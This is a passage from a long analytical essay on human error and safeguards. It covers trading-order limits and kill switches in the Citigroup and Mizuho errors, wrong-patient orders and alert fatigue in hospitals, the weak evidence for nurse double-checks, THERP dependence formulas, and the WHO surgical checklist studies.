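- A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a system can send in a given time.
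- A kill switch cancels all outstanding orders at once. Unlike the others it works after submission, and it cannot reverse a completed sale.

If the $444 billion had been spread evenly over the 349 stocks, each order would have been worth about $1.27 billion, and Citigroup's $2 billion limit would not have stopped any of them. The limit stopped some orders only because the basket was uneven and the largest orders exceeded $2 billion. The orders the trader intended would have averaged about $166,000, so the limit was about 12,000 times the average intended order.

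A limit on the whole basket would have worked much better. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had not introduced it in Europe. The FCA also found that a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume would have stopped every order. Citigroup had that block on orders going directly to exchanges, but not on those going through the algorithm. These claims are less doubtful than many about what would have prevented an accident, because they are mostly arithmetic and don't depend on whether anyone would have paid attention.

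Within two weeks Citigroup had introduced both blocks in Europe, cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. The basket limit would still miss smaller errors. If a trader typed one extra zero, $58 million would become $580 million, far below the $4 billion limit. The order would set off the $100 million soft block, but the trader could override it. A hard block at $100 million would catch the error but also stop every legitimate basket above that size. Many orders are unusual without being clearly wrong, so firms use both kinds of block and depend on a person reading the warning for orders between the two limits.

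### Mizuho, December 2005

On 8 December 2005 an employee of the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities had an order to sell one share of the staffing company J-Com for 610,000 yen, but instead offered 610,000 shares at 1 yen each. J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares. Sumida's *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade* translates and discusses the Tokyo High Court's judgment, which gives the times of the events to the second.

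When a Mizuho Securities employee entered the mistaken order, the screen displayed a warning that the price was beyond the limit, and the employee pressed Enter twice to continue. A company spokesman said the warning "shows up from time to time" and that the employee must have carelessly ignored it, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005). The newspaper also reported that UBS made almost the same mistake in 2001, when it offered 610,000 shares of another newly listed company at 16 yen instead of 16 shares at 610,000 yen.

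People noticed Mizuho's error very quickly. The order went in at 9:27:56, and at about 9:28 both a colleague and an official at the Tokyo Stock Exchange saw that something was wrong. The colleague asked the employee what the order should have been and sent a cancellation at 9:29:21. (The Japan Times Weekly reported that Mizuho noticed only after the exchange telephoned, but the court puts the first call 25 seconds after the cancellation.)

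The cancellation failed. J-Com's shares had been listed that morning, so no daily price range existed until the first trade set one. The exchange's computer then moved the rest of Mizuho's order up from 1 yen to the new minimum of 572,000 yen. The Tokyo Stock Exchange admitted in *To all investors and concerned parties* that its software could not cancel an order adjusted in this way while buyers' orders were still matching it. Mizuho tried five more times to cancel the order and three times to change it.

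By 9:33:25 Mizuho had sold 43,535 shares, three times as many as existed. At 9:35:43 it began buying them back itself. This took a minute and a half and left it with a loss of almost 40 billion yen. Eight seconds after Mizuho finished, the exchange telephoned to say it would halt trading.

Mizuho caught its error about ten minutes faster than Citigroup's trader did, but could not prevent most of the damage because it had no working way to cancel the order. A kill switch that relied on the same faulty cancellation software might not have helped.

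The minimum price kept anyone from buying J-Com for 1 yen, and it was only 6% below the price the client had wanted. The loss came from the quantity, which nothing limited. The court found the exchange grossly negligent for not stopping trading by 9:35 and awarded Mizuho 10.7 billion yen. It also held Mizuho 30% at fault, partly because the firm had no limit on the number of shares in an order and no second check after a warning. The exchange already treated orders above 5,000 shares on that market as possible errors, so a reasonable limit was not hard to find.

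### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), the payment had become stuck after a check for sanctions violations, and technical staff told an employee to enter it by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field came filled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. This looks like a lapse, and the design made it more likely, because someone who rarely used the screen had to remember a step that other screens presumably didn't need.

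A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the payment went through at the start of the next business day. A third employee caught it 90 minutes later after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours after that, and no money left Citigroup.

The third employee caught the error by looking at the bank's balances, where $81 trillion is very hard to overlook, rather than at the payment form. An official who reviews the form can make the same assumptions about it as the person who filled it in. Ted similarly found George's firewall error by looking at the system himself. The payment error is only one case, and nobody has published how many errors the second official's check normally stops.

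*Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports Citigroup's claim that it could not have executed an $81 trillion payment. That is plausible, since the sum was hundreds of times the bank's market value. But the same defence would not cover a smaller error. In 2020 Citigroup meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them about $900 million, which led to a two-year legal battle.

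### Typing errors and faulty software

Trading losses caused by faulty software need different controls from those caused by typing errors, though the two can look alike from outside. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the old code on that server sent out millions of unintended orders. The mistake happened before trading began, and no trader had typed a wrong number. Knight later paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the American rule on pre-trade controls, according to Mondaq.

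Citigroup had a smaller failure of this kind in May 2021. Its system began sending orders for one stock at about 600 per second and had generated 1,066,493 of them before staff stopped it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's own investigation traced the cause to January, when technicians switched off some checks that duplicated others. A bug caused this to disable the control against repeated orders as well. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled control would have sent it, and the exchange discovered the problem.

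A mistyped order is usually a single order of an absurd size, which a limit on value or quantity can catch. Faulty software can send many orders that each look normal, so a firm also needs limits on message rates and total exposure, and a quick way to shut the program down. Citigroup's trader eventually saw a position that did not match the intended trade, but when software creates the orders, nobody has a particular order in mind to compare them with.

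### What the rules require

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 (the Market Access Rule) applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and similar trading systems. It requires controls reasonably designed to keep customers and the broker within preset credit or capital limits, and to reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters" or appear to be duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The size and price checks can apply to each order or to orders over a short period. Brokers must also review their controls at least once a year.

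The European Union's rules for firms that trade by algorithm are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and message limits. It also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued guidance on how to apply these rules. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, ESMA regards hard blocks as mandatory, strongly recommends soft blocks, and sees it as best practice for firms to consider the same controls for orders that don't involve algorithms. Wiener Börse's *Pre trade controls* describes the checks on price, volume and value that exchanges must run themselves.

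Neither set of rules sets a maximum order size in dollars, because a sensible limit for a big bank would be useless for a small broker. A firm can therefore have every required type of control and still set the limits too high. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds among the failings FINRA's examiners have found. After the 2022 crash, ESMA and national regulators reviewed European firms' controls. They found that most firms had controls but practices differed and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

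FINRA also describes good practices relevant to Citigroup's error. When price data is missing, firms can substitute another price, such as the previous day's close. With a stored copy of that price, the trader's screen would have shown a value of around $444 billion. Firms can also require staff to follow written steps when releasing an order from a soft block and to record their reasons for a supervisor to review. That should make it much harder to override 646 warnings with one click, though it also adds work for every legitimate order that sets off a warning.

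### How often errors happen, and what false blocks cost

Nobody publishes a count of mistyped orders per million, so the error rate *p* for traders is unknown. An internal Citigroup report seen by the Financial Times listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. A near miss is a payment of the wrong amount that the bank recovers. Former regulators and risk managers said near misses that large are unusual across the industry, but banks don't have to report them to regulators, according to the Irish Times, which carried the story. The Citigroup figures cover only one bank and omit both smaller errors and the number of correct payments.

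Records of cancelled trades are a poor substitute. After American share prices briefly collapsed on 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. But they cancelled only trades at least 60% away from a reference price, so the count depends on that threshold. It also covers trades at extreme prices on one chaotic day, and one bad order can produce thousands of trades.

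The other missing number is how many correct orders the controls stop. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* acknowledges that firms find it difficult to prevent errors without "unduly inhibiting trading", but doesn't measure how much trading the controls inhibit. Suppose one order in 100,000 is wrong, and a limit stops 90% of the wrong orders and one in 1,000 of the correct ones. Out of a million orders, it would stop nine errors and about 1,000 correct orders. Each false block delays a customer while the price may be moving, and staff would reasonably come to expect any given block to be false.

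That creates pressure to relax the limits or not to use them. At the Tokyo exchange, an employee suggested halting trading during the J-Com error, but others objected that a halt would deny investors the chance to trade. At Citigroup, the wider price limit may have been sensible in March 2020, when large price moves were common, but it stayed in place for two more years. Over 14 months, traders on another Citigroup desk changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Thirty-one of those changes were increases. FINRA recommends that firms document their reasons for temporarily raising a credit limit and restore the original limit afterwards. If the system restores it automatically, nobody has to remember to do it.

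## Clinicians, warnings and second checks

Hospitals can count orders placed for the wrong patient much better than banks can count mistyped orders. Clinicians order drugs and tests on a computer, and the software logs who placed each order and when. When a doctor orders a drug for one patient, cancels it within minutes, and then orders it for someone else, the doctor most likely had the wrong patient's record open and noticed.

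### Withdrawn and re-entered orders

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) turned this pattern into a measure called retract-and-reorder. A search program looks for orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and places for a different patient within the next ten. To test the measure, the researchers interviewed clinicians by phone soon after each event. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Coincidences can cause false alarms, according to *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026). For example, a clinician might cancel a duplicate order and then happen to order the same thing for the next patient.

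Adelman and colleagues used this measure to estimate that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders, or about one in 1,700. Voluntary reports had suggested only nine such errors per hospital per year. Unlike incident reports, the new count comes with the total number of orders, which is necessary for calculating a human baseline.

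However, the measure includes only the errors that clinicians caught. If nobody notices a wrong-patient order, nobody cancels it, and the program can't find it. The measure therefore estimates *p* × *d* in the formula for expected harm, rather than *p*, and a safeguard could lower it either by preventing errors or by making people worse at noticing them. The ten-minute limit matters less. When Adelman (2022) allowed 30 minutes for the cancellation in *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*, confirmed errors rose only from 188 to 212, while false alarms doubled from 57 to 117.

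Spector and colleagues report that, in the interviews, interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors. Clicking on a neighboring name in a list, which researchers had thought was the main cause, explained only 10.6%. Typically, a doctor opens one patient's record, a nurse asks about another patient, and the doctor opens the second record to answer and then keeps entering the first patient's orders in it. This is a mode error, like the GitLab deletion.

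Adelman classified 97% of the wrong-patient errors as slips or lapses, and the clinicians had caught 93% of them without help. In contrast, between 62% and 69% of the errors in dose, route and frequency were mistakes, such as failing to adjust a dose for the patient's weight or lab results, and pharmacists and other colleagues caught a substantial share. This fits the laboratory findings on slips and mistakes. The measure favors self-detection because it counts only orders that the original clinician cancelled. But that rule applied to every type of error, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

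### Confirming the patient's identity

Adelman and colleagues then used the measure in a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw a prompt with the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to continue. A second group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. A third group had no prompt. The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

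This is much better evidence for typed confirmation than system administrators have. It doesn't show why typing worked better, and the extra time it takes may be part of the reason. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) describes another hospital's typed prompt, which clinicians said had made them aware of a wrong patient before it appeared. But in Adelman's trial, the odds of a wrong-patient order with typed confirmation were still 60% of the odds without it. A clinician can copy the initials from the open record without checking that it is the right record, just as an engineer can copy "db1" from a screen.

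Even a short pause takes up clinicians' time. Five New York emergency departments made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and each error averted took about 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or roughly three seconds on each of 1,700 orders. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many of those errors clinicians would have caught anyway, and how much harm the others would have done.

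Some hospitals let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time to prevent mix-ups. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman and others, 2019) compared this limit with a limit of four records, across 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders, and found no significant difference in wrong-patient errors. Clinicians limited to one record made these errors in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions, compared with 88.0 for those allowed four (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20).

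The trial could have missed a benefit, because clinicians who were allowed to open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions. But in emergency departments they had more than one open in about two-thirds of sessions, and limiting them to one record made no detectable difference there either. A doctor limited to one record can still switch to another patient's record to answer a question, forget to switch back, and place an order in the wrong record.

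An American safety guide had recommended the limit in 2016, largely on expert opinion. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that the latest edition drops the advice. They note that clinicians had found risky ways around the limit, such as using a colleague's login or giving orders by word of mouth.

The guide now recommends showing the patient's photograph, which adds no step for clinicians. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2.56 million orders, clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed a photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these events when photographs were displayed in a children's hospital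 system. Neither study randomized the photographs, so patients with and without them may have differed in other ways.

More distinctive names also seem to help. Newborns often have temporary names, so a neonatal unit may have both a Babygirl Jackson and a Babygirl Johnson. Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36% after one 50-bed unit began using the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". This was a before-and-after comparison, but it is some of the best support available for giving servers names that differ by more than one character.

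### Overridden drug alerts

Prescribing software also warns about the drug itself, for instance when the patient is allergic to it or it interacts with another medicine. Many of these warnings are soft blocks, and clinicians usually override them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an overall override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Some hospitals have much lower override rates. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that in a Saudi sample of 46,212 medication alerts, physicians overrode only 22% to 29%, depending on the setting.

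Overriding an alert can be the right decision. A patient with a recorded allergy may have taken the drug before without a reaction, or the doctor may know about an interaction and plan to monitor it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In many of them, pharmacists or physicians checked the stated reasons against guidelines and the patient's chart. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies. For allergy alerts the range was 63.4% to 100%, and for interaction alerts 0% to 95%.

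Differences in the alerts and the patients must explain some of this spread, but the criteria probably matter too. In one study of intensive care, reviewers judged none of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, while in another they judged 82% appropriate. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, so they were applying the same criteria, but other hospitals might have chosen different ones. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similarly wide range, from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate. I would not use any single figure for the share of overrides that are errors.

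Many alerts are irrelevant and deserve to be overridden. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, so other alerts are probably more useful. A physician who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about 13 times out of 14, but would have missed all 28 relevant ones. The five studies in Poly's review that looked at harm all reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

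Hospitals have tried to reduce irrelevant alerts by ranking alerts by severity or accounting for the patient's lab results. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review assessed clinical outcomes, so it is hard to say how much these changes help patients.

### How repetition weakens attention

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a warning that appears often and is usually irrelevant, but people ignore warnings for other reasons too. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish the effect of seeing the same alert repeatedly from overload, in which a clinician has too much to do to pick out the informative alerts. A quiet shift would relieve overload, but it might not restore attention to a warning the clinician has seen a hundred times. Timing also matters. A hospital clinician in *Experiences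 of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that an unrelated alert was a low priority when they had opened a patient's chart for a specific purpose.

These causes are hard to separate in hospital records, but experiments with computer-security warnings can vary repetition directly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes one in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and only about 2 seconds after three exposures. Part of that drop is harmless, since people don't need to keep rereading the same text. It becomes dangerous when a familiar warning appears in a new situation, because a person who only glances at it may not notice that it now names a different patient or server.

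Brain imaging suggests that attention to warnings begins to fall almost immediately. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes how the brain responds less to an image when it reappears. The review of security warnings reports a marked drop in the response of visual areas at the second viewing. By then people have hardly had time to learn that a warning is usually irrelevant, so repetition itself seems to be responsible. However, a weaker brain response doesn't prove that someone will make a worse decision.

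*When information security depends on font size* reports that habituation can also spread to new warnings that look like familiar ones. If a hospital uses the same warning box for trivial and fatal drug interactions, clinicians may learn to ignore both. The same could happen to a user who approves an AI agent's commands one after another.

A prompt to type the patient's initials is harder to dismiss out of habit, because a click won't clear it and the correct answer changes from patient to patient. But Adelman's trial ran for only about six months, and over several years clinicians might learn to copy the letters as automatically as they now click OK.

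### Number-entry errors in drug dosing

A clinician can have the right patient and the right drug and still enter the wrong number. *Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) describes a case in which a hospital had ordered a drug at 6.8 milliliters per hour, but the infusion pump was running at 68, and the patient died the next day. The pump's decimal-point key needed more force than the digit keys, so a nurse could easily press it too lightly to register, and the pump gave no feedback.

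Thimbleby and Cairns call this an "out by 10" error, meaning that the intended number and the number the device acts on differ by a factor of at least 10. A single missing decimal point or extra zero is enough to cause one. Someone reading a written dose can also miss the decimal point and take "1.0 mg" for 10 mg or ".5 mg" for 5 mg. Under American guidelines, clinicians should therefore write "1 mg" and "0.5 mg".

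Several features of ordinary devices make such errors hard to see:

- Many devices display "0." before anyone has entered a number. If the user presses the decimal point, the display doesn't change, so the next key could produce either 0.5 or 5 from what looks like the same starting point.
- One widely used pump, the Graseby 3400, silently resets the entry if the user takes more than about four seconds. A nurse who looks away halfway through 1.9 may end up with 9.
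- On another pump, the decimal point disappears for values over 100, so an attempt to enter 100.5 can produce 1005.

Experience doesn't necessarily protect people. Thimbleby and Cairns argue that skilled users look at the display less because they have learned what to expect from it.

Even someone who notices a slip may fail to correct it. Suppose a nurse entering 1.5 presses the decimal point twice, then presses delete once to remove the extra point. Some devices ignore the second point, so the delete key removes the only one, and when the nurse presses 5 the entry becomes 15. Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015) point out in *Unreliable numbers* that skilled typists often correct slips without being aware of it, which makes a faulty delete key especially hard to notice. Many devices also log only the number they accepted, so an investigator would see 15 and might blame a nurse who had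 tried to correct the entry.

Thimbleby and colleagues estimate from their laboratory work that people enter about 3.5% of numbers incorrectly on an ordinary keypad without noticing. This is a direct estimate of *p* × (1 − *d*), the share of entries that are wrong and not corrected. It is far higher than the wrong-patient rate, but it includes small errors that would do no harm, and laboratory participants have less reason to check than a nurse setting up an infusion.

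Thimbleby and Cairns built a number pad that checks the entry after every key press. If the entry can't become a valid number, for example because it contains two decimal points, the device beeps, turns the screen red and won't continue until the user corrects it. The display also starts empty and shows a large decimal point. They calculate that this kind of design could roughly halve the probability of out-by-10 errors, based on assumptions about how people mistype rather than a trial with nurses.

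Such a check would accept 68, because it is a valid number. To reject it, the pump would need to be programmed with a sensible range for the drug, much as a trading system needs a limit on order size. Prescribing software often has dose limits, but in Poly's review clinicians overrode 82% to 97% of dose alerts.

### Two people checking the same medicine

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a high-risk medicine before the first one gives it. The check is independent only if the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the prescription before learning the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse says "five milligrams of morphine, all right?", the second expects that drug and dose and may miss an error.

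The evidence that double-checking prevents errors is weak. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found only one randomized trial in a working hospital, in which a second nurse reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking.

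Simulations give more encouraging results. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) tested whether 43 pairs of nurses would notice two planted errors. All of the double-checkers noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-checkers. Only 33% of the double-checkers and 9% of the single-checkers noticed a wrong dose for the patient's weight. Nurses can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but they have to repeat the calculation to spot a wrong dose. The trial was small, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

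In *A room of errors simulation to improve pharmacy operators' knowledge* (Garnier, Butaye and colleagues, 2023), 14 pharmacy staff watched a colleague prepare chemotherapy and called out errors. They caught 70.4% of up to 25 planted errors. All of them noticed the wrong face mask, but only eight noticed that the bag contained glucose instead of saline, which was one of the most dangerous errors. The staff knew there were errors to find, whereas a checker on an ordinary ward expects the medicine to be correct and would probably miss more. However, the ward checker would not have to look for up to 25 errors in 20 minutes.

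*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) is probably the most informative study of real practice. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, where the rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses completed a double check for 93.5% of these doses, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

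Among doses that required a double check, Westbrook's team found no significant difference in errors between those that were double-checked and those that weren't. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. Perhaps nurses checked more attentively when they had a reason to, or those who chose to check were more careful anyway. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

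A second check can also make the first person less careful. One clinician in a study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed described relying on the pharmacist to catch errors in hurried orders. In another study in the same review, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the medication-ordering errors. But if doctors order less carefully because they expect this, pharmacists have more errors to catch, and some of the benefit disappears.

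### The dependence formulas

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have a standard way to account for checks that are not independent. It comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983). Its formulas convert *N*, the probability that the second check would fail if it were independent, into the probability that it fails given that the first check has failed. The table shows the results for *N* = 0.01, and the last column assumes that the first check also fails 1% of the time.

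| Dependence | Formula | Second check fails, given that the first failed | Both fail, per million errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 1% | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 5.95% | 595 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15.1% | 1,514 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50.5% | 5,050 |

Even a check with low dependence misses six times as many errors as an independent one, and a check with high dependence misses about 50 times as many. The low-dependence formula assumes that the second person is certain to repeat the first person's failure one time in 20 and is independent the other 19 times. The share of certain failures is one in seven for moderate dependence and one in two for high dependence. Training the second person has a limited effect, because a highly dependent check would still miss half of the errors that reached it even if *N* fell to zero.

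Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions by judgment so that the probability of a second failure would approach round values of about 5%, 15% and 50% when *N* is small. They did not fit the formulas to data on people checking each other's work. The analyst must also judge which level applies, based on such things as whether the two people work closely together and share the same information. Changing the level from low to high in the example multiplies the result by more than eight. The formulas are useful for showing how quickly dependence weakens a second check, but not for predicting how many errors a particular pair of nurses will miss.

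Real dependence can also fall outside the three levels. In the earlier example of conspicuous and obscure errors, the second person missed half of all errors on average but 117 of the 141 that the first person had missed. With *N* = 0.5, even the high-dependence formula predicts only about 106. Under all three formulas, the second check is less effective than an independent one, so they can't describe a pharmacist who is especially good at catching the dosing mistakes that doctors overlook.

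## Checklists in surgery, aviation and computer operations

A checklist is a written list of actions or conditions that people go through at a set point in a task, so that they don't have to remember each step. This helps even when two people check each other's work, because both can forget the same step if they work from memory. Teams usually go through the list just before something hard to reverse, such as a takeoff or a surgeon's first cut, when it is still easy to stop. They often read it aloud, which gives a nurse or a junior pilot an expected moment to mention a problem.

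*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) distinguishes normal checklists, which pilots use on every flight, from abnormal ones, which they use for emergencies and malfunctions. A pilot on short routes may go through the normal checklists three to ten times a day and hardly ever need an abnormal one. Normal checklists therefore have to work for pilots who know them by heart, while abnormal ones have to guide pilots through procedures they have rarely or never performed.

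Checklists also differ in whether people use them to do the work or to verify it. With a do-list, one pilot reads out each item, such as the flaps, and the other sets it and announces the setting. With the challenge-response method, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory and then read the list to verify the most important settings. This gives a pilot who forgot the flaps a second chance to notice. A do-list doesn't, so if an interruption makes the pilots skip an item, the omission can easily go unnoticed.

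### The surgical checklist of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery in 2008. The surgical team stops three times to go through it aloud:

- Before the anesthetic, a nurse and an anesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, the marked site of the operation and any allergies, among other things.
- Before the first incision, the whole team makes sure that everyone knows each other's name and role, and confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
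- Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, ranging from a university hospital in Seattle to a rural one in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

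Better timing of antibiotics explains part of the improvement. Staff gave antibiotics at the right time to 56% of the patients who needed them before the checklist and 83% afterwards, partly because three hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward. At one hospital this figure rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Here the checklist seems to have stopped staff from forgetting a step they already knew was important, which is the use it is best suited to.

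The fall in complications at another hospital, from 11.6% to 7.0%, is harder to explain. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including the antibiotics and the sponge count, and staff there completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist. The introductions and briefings, which nobody could measure, may have helped. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). The results were no different when an observer was in the room, but staff presumably knew about the study either way. These explanations are hard to separate without a comparison group of hospitals that did not adopt the checklist.

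### Why Ontario saw so little change

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
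|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Before: number of patients or operations | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| After: number of patients or operations | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth but not with one of nearly half. Even the observed difference, if real, would mean one death prevented in about 1,700 operations, which would be worthwhile for something that takes a few minutes. The possible reduction in complications is smaller, since the interval, from 0.90 to 1.03, excludes a reduction of more than a tenth.

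One possible explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without really using the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Leape, a Harvard researcher who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for those patients and did not fall for the rest. But teams probably skip the checklist more often when a patient is in immediate danger, so Urbach and colleagues think much of that difference comes from which patients had a completed checklist. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in a tertiary-level neurosurgical center in Nepal*, an audit of one hospital, found that staff had not filled it in for 38% of emergency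 operations.

Training may also matter. Ontario did not require formal team training, and several of the studies that found large benefits had combined a checklist with extensive training. Still, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used an educational program or other special measure to introduce their checklists.

Ontario's patients also had less to gain from checklists, because most went home the same day and a fifth of the operations were on the eye. This can't fully explain the result, since deaths did not fall significantly among emergency patients either (4.51% before and 4.12% after).

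The earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If the six had published studies and the three had not, the checklist would have looked very effective. Urbach and colleagues avoided this bias by including nearly every hospital in the province, but they relied on administrative records, which are a poor way to count complications. In a critique published by Longwoods, people who had led the checklist's introduction in Canada objected to the study's methods and worried that the study would harm patients.

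Randomized trials can help resolve the disagreement, which before-and-after comparisons can't settle. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, found two randomized trials. In the first, Chaudhary and colleagues randomly assigned 700 patients at an Indian hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell significantly with the checklist, but the total complication rate did not. The staff knew which group each patient was in and may have carried checklist habits over to patients in the other group, which would have hidden some of the checklist's benefit.

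The other was a stepped-wedge trial of 4,475 operations at two Norwegian hospitals. In this design, departments start using the checklist at different times in a random order, and those still waiting are compared with those that have started. Total complications, infections and bleeding all fell significantly. However, the researchers excluded the 25.6% of operations in the checklist phase in which teams had not complied. If those patients were sicker than average, leaving them out made the checklist look better than it was. Patients in the checklist group were also more likely to need emergency surgery, which would have made the checklist look worse.

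Based on the two trials, the checklist probably prevents some complications when teams use it properly. But Ontario's results are a good reason not to expect deaths to fall by nearly half wherever a government makes it compulsory.

### Checklists for a crisis

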